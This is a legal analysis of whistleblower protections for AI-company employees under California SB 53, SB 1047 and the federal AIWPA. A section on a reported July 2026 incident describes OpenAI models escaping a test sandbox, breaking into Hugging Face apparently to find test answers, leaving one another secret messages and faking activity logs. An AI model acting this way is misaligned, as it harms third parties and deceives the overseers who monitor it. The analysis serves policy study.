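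The definition of catastrophic risk first sets a threshold for harm. The model must "materially contribute" to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

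Meeting the damage figure may not be enough to protect a whistleblower. Suppose an employee foresees a cyberattack that would destroy $2 billion worth of business records without hurting anyone. That would be a catastrophic risk, but she must also show a danger to public health or safety, and a developer could argue that losing records endangers neither.

All of the harm must arise from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, an employee might be unable to report it as a catastrophic risk. A realistic example is a chatbot that reinforces users' delusions, which Legal 500 says can contribute to mental health crises. Even if the chatbot seriously harmed thousands of people, each crisis would probably be a separate incident.

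The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or committing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
3. evading the control of its developer or user

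As the institute notes, the second item excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. An employee who found that a model could help a criminal gang shut down a region's hospitals would have to show that the model would act alone or escape control. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave the gang precise instructions.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The second is risk from lawful federal activity, and the third is risk from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information will probably matter most in disputes about weapons, because a developer can argue that a model only repeated what was in scientific journals. SB 1047 had a narrower version that applied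 only if "an ordinary person" could reasonably get the information elsewhere.

SB 53's transparency rules apply to frontier models, but its whistleblower clause refers to "foundation" models, a term for general-purpose models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller models.

### Violations of SB 53

A covered employee may also report the developer's violations of the act's transparency rules without having to show that anyone is in danger. For example, she could report that a large developer did not follow its published safety framework, left required information out of a transparency report, or changed its framework without publishing a justification. She could also report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, although the act excuses statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

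In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). An employee who had made the same claim to the Attorney General would likely have been protected from retaliation, even if the claim proved wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it.

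Another reportable violation is a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's final text lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

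The act contains two versions of this list. The version in the Business and Professions Code, summarised above, determines what a developer must report. The version in the Labor Code determines who is a covered employee, and it also includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage or loss. A security engineer who protects weights therefore has a stronger claim to be a covered employee than she would under the first version. But a developer would not have to report a theft that caused only financial loss, so she could not disclose the developer's failure to report it as a violation.

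An employee who warns that an incident is likely has less protection than one who reports that the company concealed an incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect warnings about the risk of critical safety incidents on their own. If an employee thinks her company may lose control of a model and five people may be injured, she has foreseen a critical safety incident but not a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would have to find a violation, such as a broken promise in the company's safety framework.

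### The AIWPA's two categories

The AIWPA protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The text from the U.S. Congress defines a security vulnerability as any lapse "that could potentially allow emerging artificial intelligence technology to be acquired" by theft or other means. "Emerging" technology is technology at or beyond the state of the art at the time. An engineer would therefore be protected if she reported that a foreign government could copy the weights of an unreleased model. She would not have to show that anyone had tried, or what they would do with the model.

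An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition doesn't require a minimum number of casualties, a single incident or a cause from a set list. It could cover a chatbot that harms users one at a time and a model that helps a gang attack hospitals.

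However, the AIWPA requires the employee to report a failure to respond to a danger, not only the danger itself. If she tells her manager about a serious danger the same day she discovers it, the company has had no time to respond badly and could argue that she did not report an AI violation. A court might answer that Congress plainly meant to protect this first warning as well, since the bill covers reports to supervisors. SB 53 avoids the problem by protecting a report that the company's activities "pose" a danger. The AIWPA's sponsors could do the same by adding the danger itself to the definition of an AI violation.

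The federal bill also does not cover breaches of state law or company policy unless they involve a federal violation or a substantial and specific danger. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends adding failures to follow internal safety protocols, citing OpenAI's reportedly rushed tests of GPT-4o as an example. SB 53 already covers many such failures at large developers. The federal bill and SB 53 would therefore complement each other, since each protects some reports that the other does not.

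### Reasonable cause and good faith

"Reasonable cause to believe" requires that the employee believe what she reports and that the facts available to her give a reasonable person grounds for the same belief. The AIWPA's phrase, "reasonably believes", sets much the same standard. The bill's wording requires more than good faith, although Luskin describes good faith as the only requirement.

Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who makes an honest report based on weak evidence can therefore be entitled to use the channel without being protected from retaliation.

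For example, a safety researcher reads a log in which a model seems to copy itself to an outside server. She sincerely believes it is escaping and could attack hospitals, and reports this through the internal channel. A second log, which she could have opened in a minute, shows that the "outside" server was part of the test. Her manager works out who sent the report and demotes her.

Suppose a researcher makes a mistaken report in good faith, having not checked a second log that was available to her. Her good faith entitles her to use the reporting channel. But the company could argue that any competent researcher would have checked the second log, so she had no reasonable cause for her belief. If a court agreed, SB 53's ban on retaliation would not protect her. If she had not had access to that log, the same report would probably have been protected.

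The lower standard for the channel makes sense because a company can check a weak warning with little effort and would rather hear it than miss a real danger. The higher standard for protection is harder to justify for reports that never leave the company. SB 1047 had a similar mismatch, so Wiener probably carried it over.

### A danger expected to kill 40 people

Suppose a covered employee at a large developer finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a chemical weapon. She estimates that an attack on a crowded train would kill 40 people. Her managers decide to release the model anyway.

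An employee who expects a chemical attack to kill 40 people may still meet SB 53's risk test, although the threshold is more than 50. First, serious injuries count as well as deaths, and an attack that killed 40 people would probably injure many more. Second, the law covers a risk of harming more than 50 people, even if the average or most likely number is lower. Suppose she thinks that an attack has a 75 per cent chance of harming 20 people and a 25 per cent chance of harming 100. The average is 40, but there is a 25 per cent chance that the attack would harm more than 50.

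That figure applies only if someone carries out an attack. She would also have to show that an attack was likely enough to make the overall risk "material", and SB 53 does not specify the probability required. A court would probably accept a lower probability for a mass poisoning than for a minor accident, but the wording does not guarantee it.

An employee who believes that an attack could not kill or seriously injure more than 40 people in total does not meet the catastrophic risk test. The list of critical safety incidents does not cover her concern either, because nothing has happened yet. She could still report that the company broke a promise in its safety framework, but SB 53 requires frameworks to address only catastrophic risks, so the company might have made no promise about a smaller danger.

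Her case would be much simpler under the AIWPA. A danger of 40 deaths is clearly substantial, and a known ability to help make a particular kind of weapon is fairly specific. The managers failed to respond if they released the model without fixing the problem. The company could still dispute whether the danger was specific enough, but it could not argue that 40 deaths are too few.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

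The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face raises a different problem because it was alarming but caused little direct harm. For a cybersecurity test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined its models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers.

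Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nobody reported any injuries.

Suppose a covered employee at another large developer learns of a similar intrusion, and the company decides to keep it secret. She could first argue that the company must report it as a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the July events and concluded that only the deception category could apply, because the other three require actual harm. They found each element of that category uncertain:

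- **Deception:** the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they might simply have used every available means to complete the task.
- **Evaluation:** SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad.
- **Increased risk:** the incident had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to meet, since the July intrusion caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

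State officials reached a firmer conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are much better evidence of deception than an escape alone. They do not settle whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe, although that is easier to argue because about 700 agents joined the attack.

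The employee does not need to be right about the law. If she had seen faked logs, she could reasonably believe that the company had to report the incident, even if a court later disagreed. But Snow's statement would weaken her claim, because the company could say that the state had publicly taken the opposite view of a similar event. She might also have to wait, because a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident. If she went to the Attorney General on the third day, there might not yet be a violation.

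Her second option is to report a continuing danger. SB 53's list of causes includes an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and the intrusion would show that the company's models could do both. She would still have to connect that evidence to a future incident that could harm more than 50 people. If the company kept running the same models in the same sandbox, she could argue that they might break into a hospital or a power company next time. That argument is plausible, but a court might find the danger too speculative to be "specific".

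She might have a stronger case under the transparency rules. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the company had promised to isolate and monitor its test environments but had done neither, she could report that it had broken its framework. A public claim that its models had never escaped could also be a materially false statement. Both arguments depend on what the company had promised or said, not on the harm that the intrusion caused.

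Under the AIWPA, she could report the sandbox flaw as a security vulnerability if she reasonably believed that someone could use it to steal an advanced model. The theft of Hugging Face's data would not be enough, because this category concerns the theft of AI technology. She could also report an AI violation if the company had failed to respond properly to the danger. Keeping the intrusion secret from the victim would be strong evidence of such a failure. The company would have a better defence if it had instead stopped the tests, repaired the flaw and warned the victim.

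The timing of an employee's report would matter. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who had warned the government in June that managers were ignoring that activity would have had a fairly strong claim under the AIWPA, but a much weaker one under SB 53's risk test.

She might also have a claim unrelated to AI law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not tell its models to attack Hugging Face. But an employee who reasonably believed her company had committed a crime could rely on section 1102.5, and the AIWPA also covers violations of federal law.

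Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text gives that view some support. The bill would have required developers to report incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of technical controls. An incident did not have to involve deception or injury. A developer could still have disputed that an incident had increased the risk, but an employee would have had a clearer violation to report than under SB 53.

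### Arguments over the threshold

Legislators had reasons for setting the threshold high. SB 53's findings describe a need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Office of Emergency Services similarly told Mission Local, in reference to incident reports, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Many smaller harms are already illegal, so employees can report them under section 1102.5. A numerical threshold also gives companies some assurance that an employee cannot disclose confidential research merely because she thinks a product is unwise.

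The Institute for Law & AI objects that AI risks are too new and uncertain for employees to calculate the harm, and worries that the threshold will discourage them from speaking up. It adds that the wording implies a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to raise with the government. It calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with general laws such as New York's, which can cover a significant danger to even one person.

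The objection about uncertainty is the stronger of the two. Engineers can estimate how many people a bridge collapse would kill because bridges have collapsed before. Nobody has comparable records for chemical attacks planned with an AI model, and two competent researchers could reach estimates of 5 and 5,000 deaths. A threshold of 50 therefore gives an employee little certainty, even though it looks more precise than "substantial danger". The reasonable-cause standard protects her if her estimate is wrong, but she must decide whether to report before she knows whether a court will consider the estimate reasonable.

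Arnold and Llerena make a related argument about companies' incident reports. Officials often need more information to tell whether an incident shows an increased risk, and a report is supposed to provide it. They suggest broad categories for simple reports and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for whistleblowers. An employee may see only part of the evidence, and the law requires little of her employer beyond not silencing or punishing her. Companies would face some extra lawsuits and disclosures of confidential information, but that harm seems modest compared with missing an early warning.

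In response to the July intrusion, OpenAI proposed in August 2026 that California broaden SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legislative session had only days left, and it is unclear whether legislators acted on the request. The amendment would let employees report a developer's failure to monitor its models as a violation of SB 53, without having to estimate how many people might die.

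## Who may receive a report, and what contracts may not forbid

An employee who reports on a protected subject can still lose her protection by telling the wrong person. SB 1047 named two state officials as recipients. SB 53 kept one of them and added federal authorities and people inside the company, and the AIWPA also covers reports to Congress. None of the three protects an employee who reports directly to the public.

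### The permitted recipients

The table leaves aside section 1102.5, which separately lets any California employee report a violation of law to a government agency or a manager.

| Recipient | SB 1047, final text (August 2024) | SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | AIWPA, as introduced (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| California Labor Commissioner | Yes | No | Probably |
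| Federal agencies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Members and committees of Congress | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A superior | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague who can investigate | Implied | Only if also a covered employee | Yes |
| The press or the public | No | No | No |

California's SB 1047 expressly banned retaliation only for reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Its final text also promised contractors' staff the "same anonymity and protections against retaliation" as the developer's own employees when they used its internal channel, but did not specify those protections. If a manager had demoted an engineer for warning him about a dangerous but lawful model, the engineer would have had to ask a court to infer a ban on such retaliation.

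SB 53 names internal recipients, but according to FindLaw's copy, a colleague qualifies only if she is "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The Institute for Law & AI considers this an advantage because it encourages employees to approach the people best able to assess a risk. But an employee might reasonably take her concern to a company lawyer who investigates misconduct and has no role in safety incidents. That lawyer may not be a covered employee, in which case SB 53 might not protect the report.

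The AIWPA, a bill in the U.S. Congress, is more lenient. It protects a report to anyone working for the employer whom the employee "reasonably believes" can investigate or act, even if she is wrong about that person's powers. Outside the company, she may report to the US Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or any member or committee of Congress. She may also testify or assist in an official investigation.

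Much of this list seems to be based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limits the agencies to federal ones. The AIWPA omits the word "federal", so state agencies probably qualify too. That could matter because no federal body has clear responsibility for catastrophic AI risks.

### Whether "federal authority" includes Congress

SB 53 does not define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term is broad on its face but may exclude members of Congress, and Luskin raises the same doubt. An "authority" is normally a body that can take official action. A congressional committee fits that description fairly well because it can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but a member who sits on no relevant committee fits it badly. New York's section 740 names Congress, so California's legislators had a model if they wanted to include Congress. But they chose a general term rather than a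 list of agencies, which a court could read broadly.

The question became practical in September 2026, when Senator Hawley wrote to OpenAI to ask about the Hugging Face intrusion and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about reports that the company's agents had evaded safeguards more widely, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A covered employee might think the company's answers left out a serious danger and call the senator's office. If the danger broke no law, her protection would depend on whether a senator is a "federal authority". She could avoid that problem by calling a federal agency instead, but the agency might have no inquiry under way.

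Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 is California's or the federal one. In a California statute, the term normally refers to the state's own officer, and SB 53 lets covered employees use a whistleblower hotline that the state Attorney General runs. The US Attorney General would qualify either way as a federal authority.

### Two state offices for two kinds of report

Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not let covered employees report a catastrophic risk to the same office. The Institute for Law & AI calls this arrangement "perhaps unusual". In July 2025, according to the California Assembly (2025), the bill had the Attorney General administering incident reports, so one office would have received both developers' and employees' reports. The September amendments separated them.

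Legislators do not seem to have explained the split, but the offices have different jobs. According to the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which is what an emergency agency ordinarily does. The Attorney General enforces SB 53 against developers and already takes calls from whistleblowers, so it makes sense for employees to report violations there. The case for sending that office warnings about lawful dangers is weaker, because the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for it to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The emergency office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

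Dividing reports between two offices could leave each with only part of the evidence. If a safety researcher thinks that one of her company's confidential risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services plays down a danger, SB 53 directs her objection to the Attorney General instead. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations to any government agency, but it protects her in contacting the emergency office only if she reasonably believes that the company broke a law, for instance by making a materially false statement. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, so her objection might still reach the emergency office.

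The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that links to a portal where members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Employees can use the portal too, but it is little help for warning of future harm, because most of the listed incidents require harm that has already happened. According to Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Using the portal also gives employees no separate protection from retaliation.

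### SB 53's internal channel

SB 53 requires an internal channel only at large frontier developers. Suppose a covered employee at one believes in good faith that managers have ignored a test showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The process has four steps:

1. She reports her concern to the company anonymously.
2. Every month, the company tells her how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
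3. At least once a quarter, the company shares reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share her report with that person.

The employee can go to the Attorney General at any point without first raising her concern inside the company, unlike most employees who rely on New York's section 740. The monthly updates help her decide whether to go outside the company, and the quarterly reports make it harder for a manager to keep a concern from the board.

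To update an anonymous whistleblower, the company needs a system that carries messages both ways, such as a website where she logs in with a case number. The timetable is slow for an urgent danger. A company could release the model in April and not tell its directors about her warning until June without breaking the rule.

SB 53's exception for accused officers removes the company's duty to share a report with them, but does not forbid the company to share it. The exception also applies only if the employee has "alleged wrongdoing" by the officer. If she reports that someone hid a test result, without knowing that the chief executive ordered it, her report still goes to the chief executive.

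SB 1047 had the same monthly and quarterly timetable but differed in other respects.

| | SB 1047, final text (August 2024) | SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must provide a channel | All developers of covered models | Large frontier developers |
| People who may use it | Employees, including those of contractors working on covered models | Covered employees |
| Subjects | Violations of the bill's safety rules or any other law; misleading statements about the safety protocol; failure to disclose known risks to employees | Danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's transparency rules |
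| Officers and directors who need not receive a report | Those whose "acts or omissions" it implicates | Those whom the employee accuses |
| Records | Kept for at least seven years | No rule |

SB 1047's exception would have covered the chief executive in the example, because the report implicated his acts even though the employee did not name him. Its seven-year rule would also have helped an employee later prove that the company had received her warning. SB 53's channel is better in one respect, because it accepts reports about a danger itself.

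The AIWPA protects an employee who reports to her supervisor, but it does not require companies to set up an internal reporting channel, so she may have no anonymous way to report within the company.

### What "reasonable" leaves open

SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" but does not specify who should run it. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive they might want to report. SB 53 sets no rules on who inside the company may read a report, and it does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote it.

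The institute points out that people who report anonymously are easier to identify when other staff cannot use the channel. Suppose a developer opens its channel only to its 40 covered employees. If a report describes a test that five of them saw, the company has five suspects before it considers the writing style or checks who opened the file. Opening the channel to all staff would help protect people who report widely known problems, but it would not help these five. They would be safer if an outside firm received reports and removed identifying details before passing them on.

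Section 1102.5 also protects employees whom SB 53's clause does not cover if they report a violation of law through the company's internal channel, because the people who receive the report have authority to investigate. However, the company does not have to give these employees access to the channel.

An employee who reports to the Attorney General gets no general promise of anonymity. Labor Code section 1102.7 requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53, as Luskin notes, bars the Attorney General from compromising a covered employee's confidentiality in the annual summary. Neither rule expressly covers a later investigation in which officials question the company.

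### Notice to employees

Every frontier developer, large or not, must give covered employees a clear notice of their rights. It can display the notice permanently and provide an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send covered employees a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. SB 1047 offered much the same choice, but it also required the notice to mention that contractors' employees could use the internal channel. The AIWPA has no notice requirement.

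The notice matters most to an employee who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement and assumes it always binds her. It would be more useful if it listed the permitted recipients, since she can lose her protection by reporting to anyone else. SB 53 does not expressly require such a list.

### Contracts that block reports

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that would prevent its covered employees from making protected reports. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to agreements that employees signed before the law took effect in January 2026. A second provision bars new contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting violations under section 1102.5. That section already prohibited such rules and policies but did not mention contracts.

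SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to prevent reports by any means, "including through terms and conditions of employment". Both California texts use the word "prevent", which is narrower than the SEC's rule against any action to "impede" a report. A contract that required an employee to give the company's lawyers 30 days' notice before contacting a regulator would clearly impede a report, but the developer could argue that it only delayed one. OpenAI's exit agreements, which put vested equity at risk, raise a similar question. A court would probably decide that a threat to take away millions of dollars prevents a report, but legislators could have settled the point by adding "or discourages".

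By contrast, section 3(c) of the AIWPA provides that no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the rights and remedies in the bill. An employer could not use a confidentiality agreement to defeat a retaliation claim, but the bill does not expressly forbid employers from asking staff to sign overbroad agreements.

A dispute at Google DeepMind's British offices in autumn 2026 shows why that difference matters. British law voids any term of a worker's contract to the extent that it bars a protected disclosure. But some researchers had contracts that prohibited them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared it would silence colleagues anyway. Google said in November that it had dropped the restriction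 on former staff from new contracts. Existing contracts did not change, but an executive told employees that the company would not enforce the restriction against people who left.

An employee who cannot afford a lawyer may obey a void clause for years. SB 53 handles this problem better because a developer breaks the law by making the agreement, so the employee does not have to test it by speaking. The most protective statute would both void such clauses and prohibit developers from making them.

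### What a developer can still enforce

Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable against disclosures that are not protected reports. A developer can sue a covered employee who gives its training methods to a competitor or a journalist, even if she has also described them to the Attorney General. SB 53 also does not stop a non-disparagement clause from barring public criticism, although other laws may limit such clauses.

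SB 53 protects employees who disclose trade secrets in a protected report more than section 1102.5 does. Section 1102.5 exempts employers who act against employees for disclosing trade secrets, and SB 53's clause has no such exemption. A covered employee can therefore give the Attorney General unpublished test results that show a catastrophic danger, and the developer cannot use her contract to stop her. The developer might still sue under federal trade secret law, which gives immunity only for reports of suspected violations of law. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but a state statute cannot remove a federal claim.

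The AIWPA protects "any lawful act" of reporting. An employer might argue that disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if the reported danger involves no violation of law. Congress could remove this risk by extending the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to every report that the AIWPA protects.

### Arbitration

Many employment contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The AIWPA's rule against waivers expressly covers agreements that require arbitration or mediation before an employee seeks relief under the bill. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took more than 180 days to decide, ask for a jury trial, whatever their contract said. Luskin describes the bill as voiding arbitration agreements, which is slightly too broad because an agreement could still apply to other disputes, such as one over an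 unpaid bonus.

SB 53 has no such rule, which Luskin considers a weakness. But California could do little about this, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of a liability under the bill, but a developer would probably have invoked the federal act to keep that provision from voiding an arbitration clause. Congress can make an exception to the act. This is one of the strongest practical reasons for a federal whistleblower clause, because private arbitration can keep the public from learning about a safety dispute even when the employee wins.

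### The Coxon and Hubinger statements

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

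There is no report that Anthropic retaliated against either man. Coxon resigned by choice after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He lost them under an ordinary vesting schedule, not an exit agreement like OpenAI's. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*.

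Coxon and Hubinger were probably not whistleblowers in the legal sense, although the headline of Mills (2026), an Axios interview with Coxon in *Scoop*, calls him one. If a company punished an employee for posts like theirs, SB 53 and the AIWPA would probably offer no protection, because neither treats the public as a recipient. Some officials surely saw Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people overnight according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But a court would be unlikely to accept the argument that a post on X therefore counts as a report to the Attorney General and the employee's own managers, because that would make the list of recipients meaningless.

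If the two men had sent the same words to the Attorney General, Hubinger would have had the better claim under SB 53, because his job probably makes him a covered employee and human extinction is well above the threshold of 50 deaths. He would still have had to show that a general forecast about future AI described a "specific" danger from Anthropic's activities. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and that job may not have made him responsible for safety incidents. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so he was not alleging a violation.

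The AIWPA would cover both men as workers, but Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was trying its best would be hard to reconcile with a claim that it had failed to respond properly to a danger. An employee in California might have a stronger claim under sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which bar employers from controlling employees' political activities. Coxon called for AI companies to coordinate and perhaps to pause, and a court might treat that as political.

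Legislators have good reason to be careful about public disclosure, because a post that describes a security flaw or a route to a weapon could cause the harm it warns about. Officials can remove such details before publishing anything, as SB 1047 would have allowed. But this reason applies to confidential evidence, and the reported statements by Coxon and Hubinger were opinions and a general account of their field. A statute could protect criticism of that kind and still let companies punish leaks. The Right to Warn letter asked companies for roughly that protection in its first principle in 2024, and none of these texts provides it.

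Public criticism can also get results that a confidential report may not. Within days of Coxon's posts, Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans in Congress called for new AI rules. The Korea Times described the response as broader than that to earlier warnings from AI company staff.

The European Union's whistleblower directive offers a compromise on disclosing confidential evidence. It protects people who go public if they first reported a breach of law to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public. A similar rule in SB 53, extended to catastrophic risks, would protect a safety researcher who went public because the Attorney General had not answered their warning and the model was still on sale.

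## What an employee can win after retaliation, and whether it works

Suppose a safety engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco earns $400,000 a year. She tells the California Attorney General that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. Six weeks later, the company fires her, citing poor performance. She is a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 protects her report.

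An employee fired after reporting a concern has to show that the report played a part in her dismissal, and what she can win depends on the statute she uses. California's SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than most employment claims, but it does not list the compensation a court can award. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), which Congress has not passed, lists generous compensation but would require her to complain to a federal agency first.

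### The burden of proof in SB 53

The engineer can sue the company in a California court. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, in the copy published by FindLaw, divides the dispute over the company's motive into two stages:

1. She must show by "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was "a contributing factor" in the dismissal. It does not have to be the main reason.
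2. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

She might present years of good performance reviews and a message in which her manager complained about the report. The company might present written warnings about missed deadlines. It has a good defence if managers wrote those warnings before she went to the Attorney General, but it will struggle if they wrote them afterwards.

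The higher standard at the second stage matters when the evidence is mixed. Jurors might accept that the report contributed to the dismissal, but also think it slightly more likely than not that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company would win on that point under the usual civil standard but lose under SB 53, because clear and convincing evidence must make a fact highly probable.

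Wiener took this test from section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which governs lawsuits under California's general whistleblower law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised section 1102.6 in nearly the same terms when analysing an unrelated bill. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, the California Supreme Court confirmed in January 2022 that courts must use this test for section 1102.5 claims. Some courts had been using an older test that required the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. SB 53 therefore gives covered employees who report a danger that breaks no law the same advantage that other California employees have when they report a violation of law.

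Under the literal wording of SB 53, the test is whether an activity "proscribed by this section" contributed to the dismissal, but the section proscribes retaliation, not reporting. Legislators plainly meant the employee's protected report. Section 1102.6 has the same drafting mistake, but courts have still applied the test sensibly.

Shifting the burden of proof helps the engineer only with the reason for her dismissal. If the company disputes that she is a covered employee, or that she had reasonable cause for her belief, she has to prove those points.

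### Court orders during the lawsuit

A lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 lets the engineer ask for a temporary order while she waits. A California court normally considers how likely the applicant is to win and which side would suffer more harm. Under SB 53, the engineer needs to show only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the court must then issue an appropriate order. The court must also consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order does not prevent the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

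SB 53 does not specify what a temporary order may contain. A court could probably make the company reinstate a fired employee, or keep paying her, until the case ends. For a safety researcher, returning early may matter more than money paid later, because by the end of the case the company may have released the model she was worried about and several successors. Returning early would also strengthen her position in settlement talks. But a company that no longer trusts her might pay her to stay at home, without access to the work that concerned her.

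### Damages, deadlines and the $10,000 penalty

SB 53 lets a court award "reasonable attorney's fees" to an employee who wins, but it does not mention back pay, permanent reinstatement or damages. Luskin criticises this omission and predicts extra litigation over what employees can recover. Greenberg Traurig, however, advises employers that covered employees may seek "damages for any harm suffered", and the Institute for Law & AI also assumes that damages are available.

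Greenberg Traurig and the institute are probably right that an employee can recover damages under SB 53. Like SB 53, section 1102.5 does not list damages, yet Seyfarth notes that employers who violate it are liable for them. But section 1105 of the Labor Code expressly preserves an employee's right to damages for violations of the chapter that contains section 1102.5, and legislators put SB 53's clause in a new chapter without repeating that provision. A developer could argue that they meant to leave damages out, although SB 53's detailed rules on proof would make little sense if the employee could win only a court order and her legal fees.

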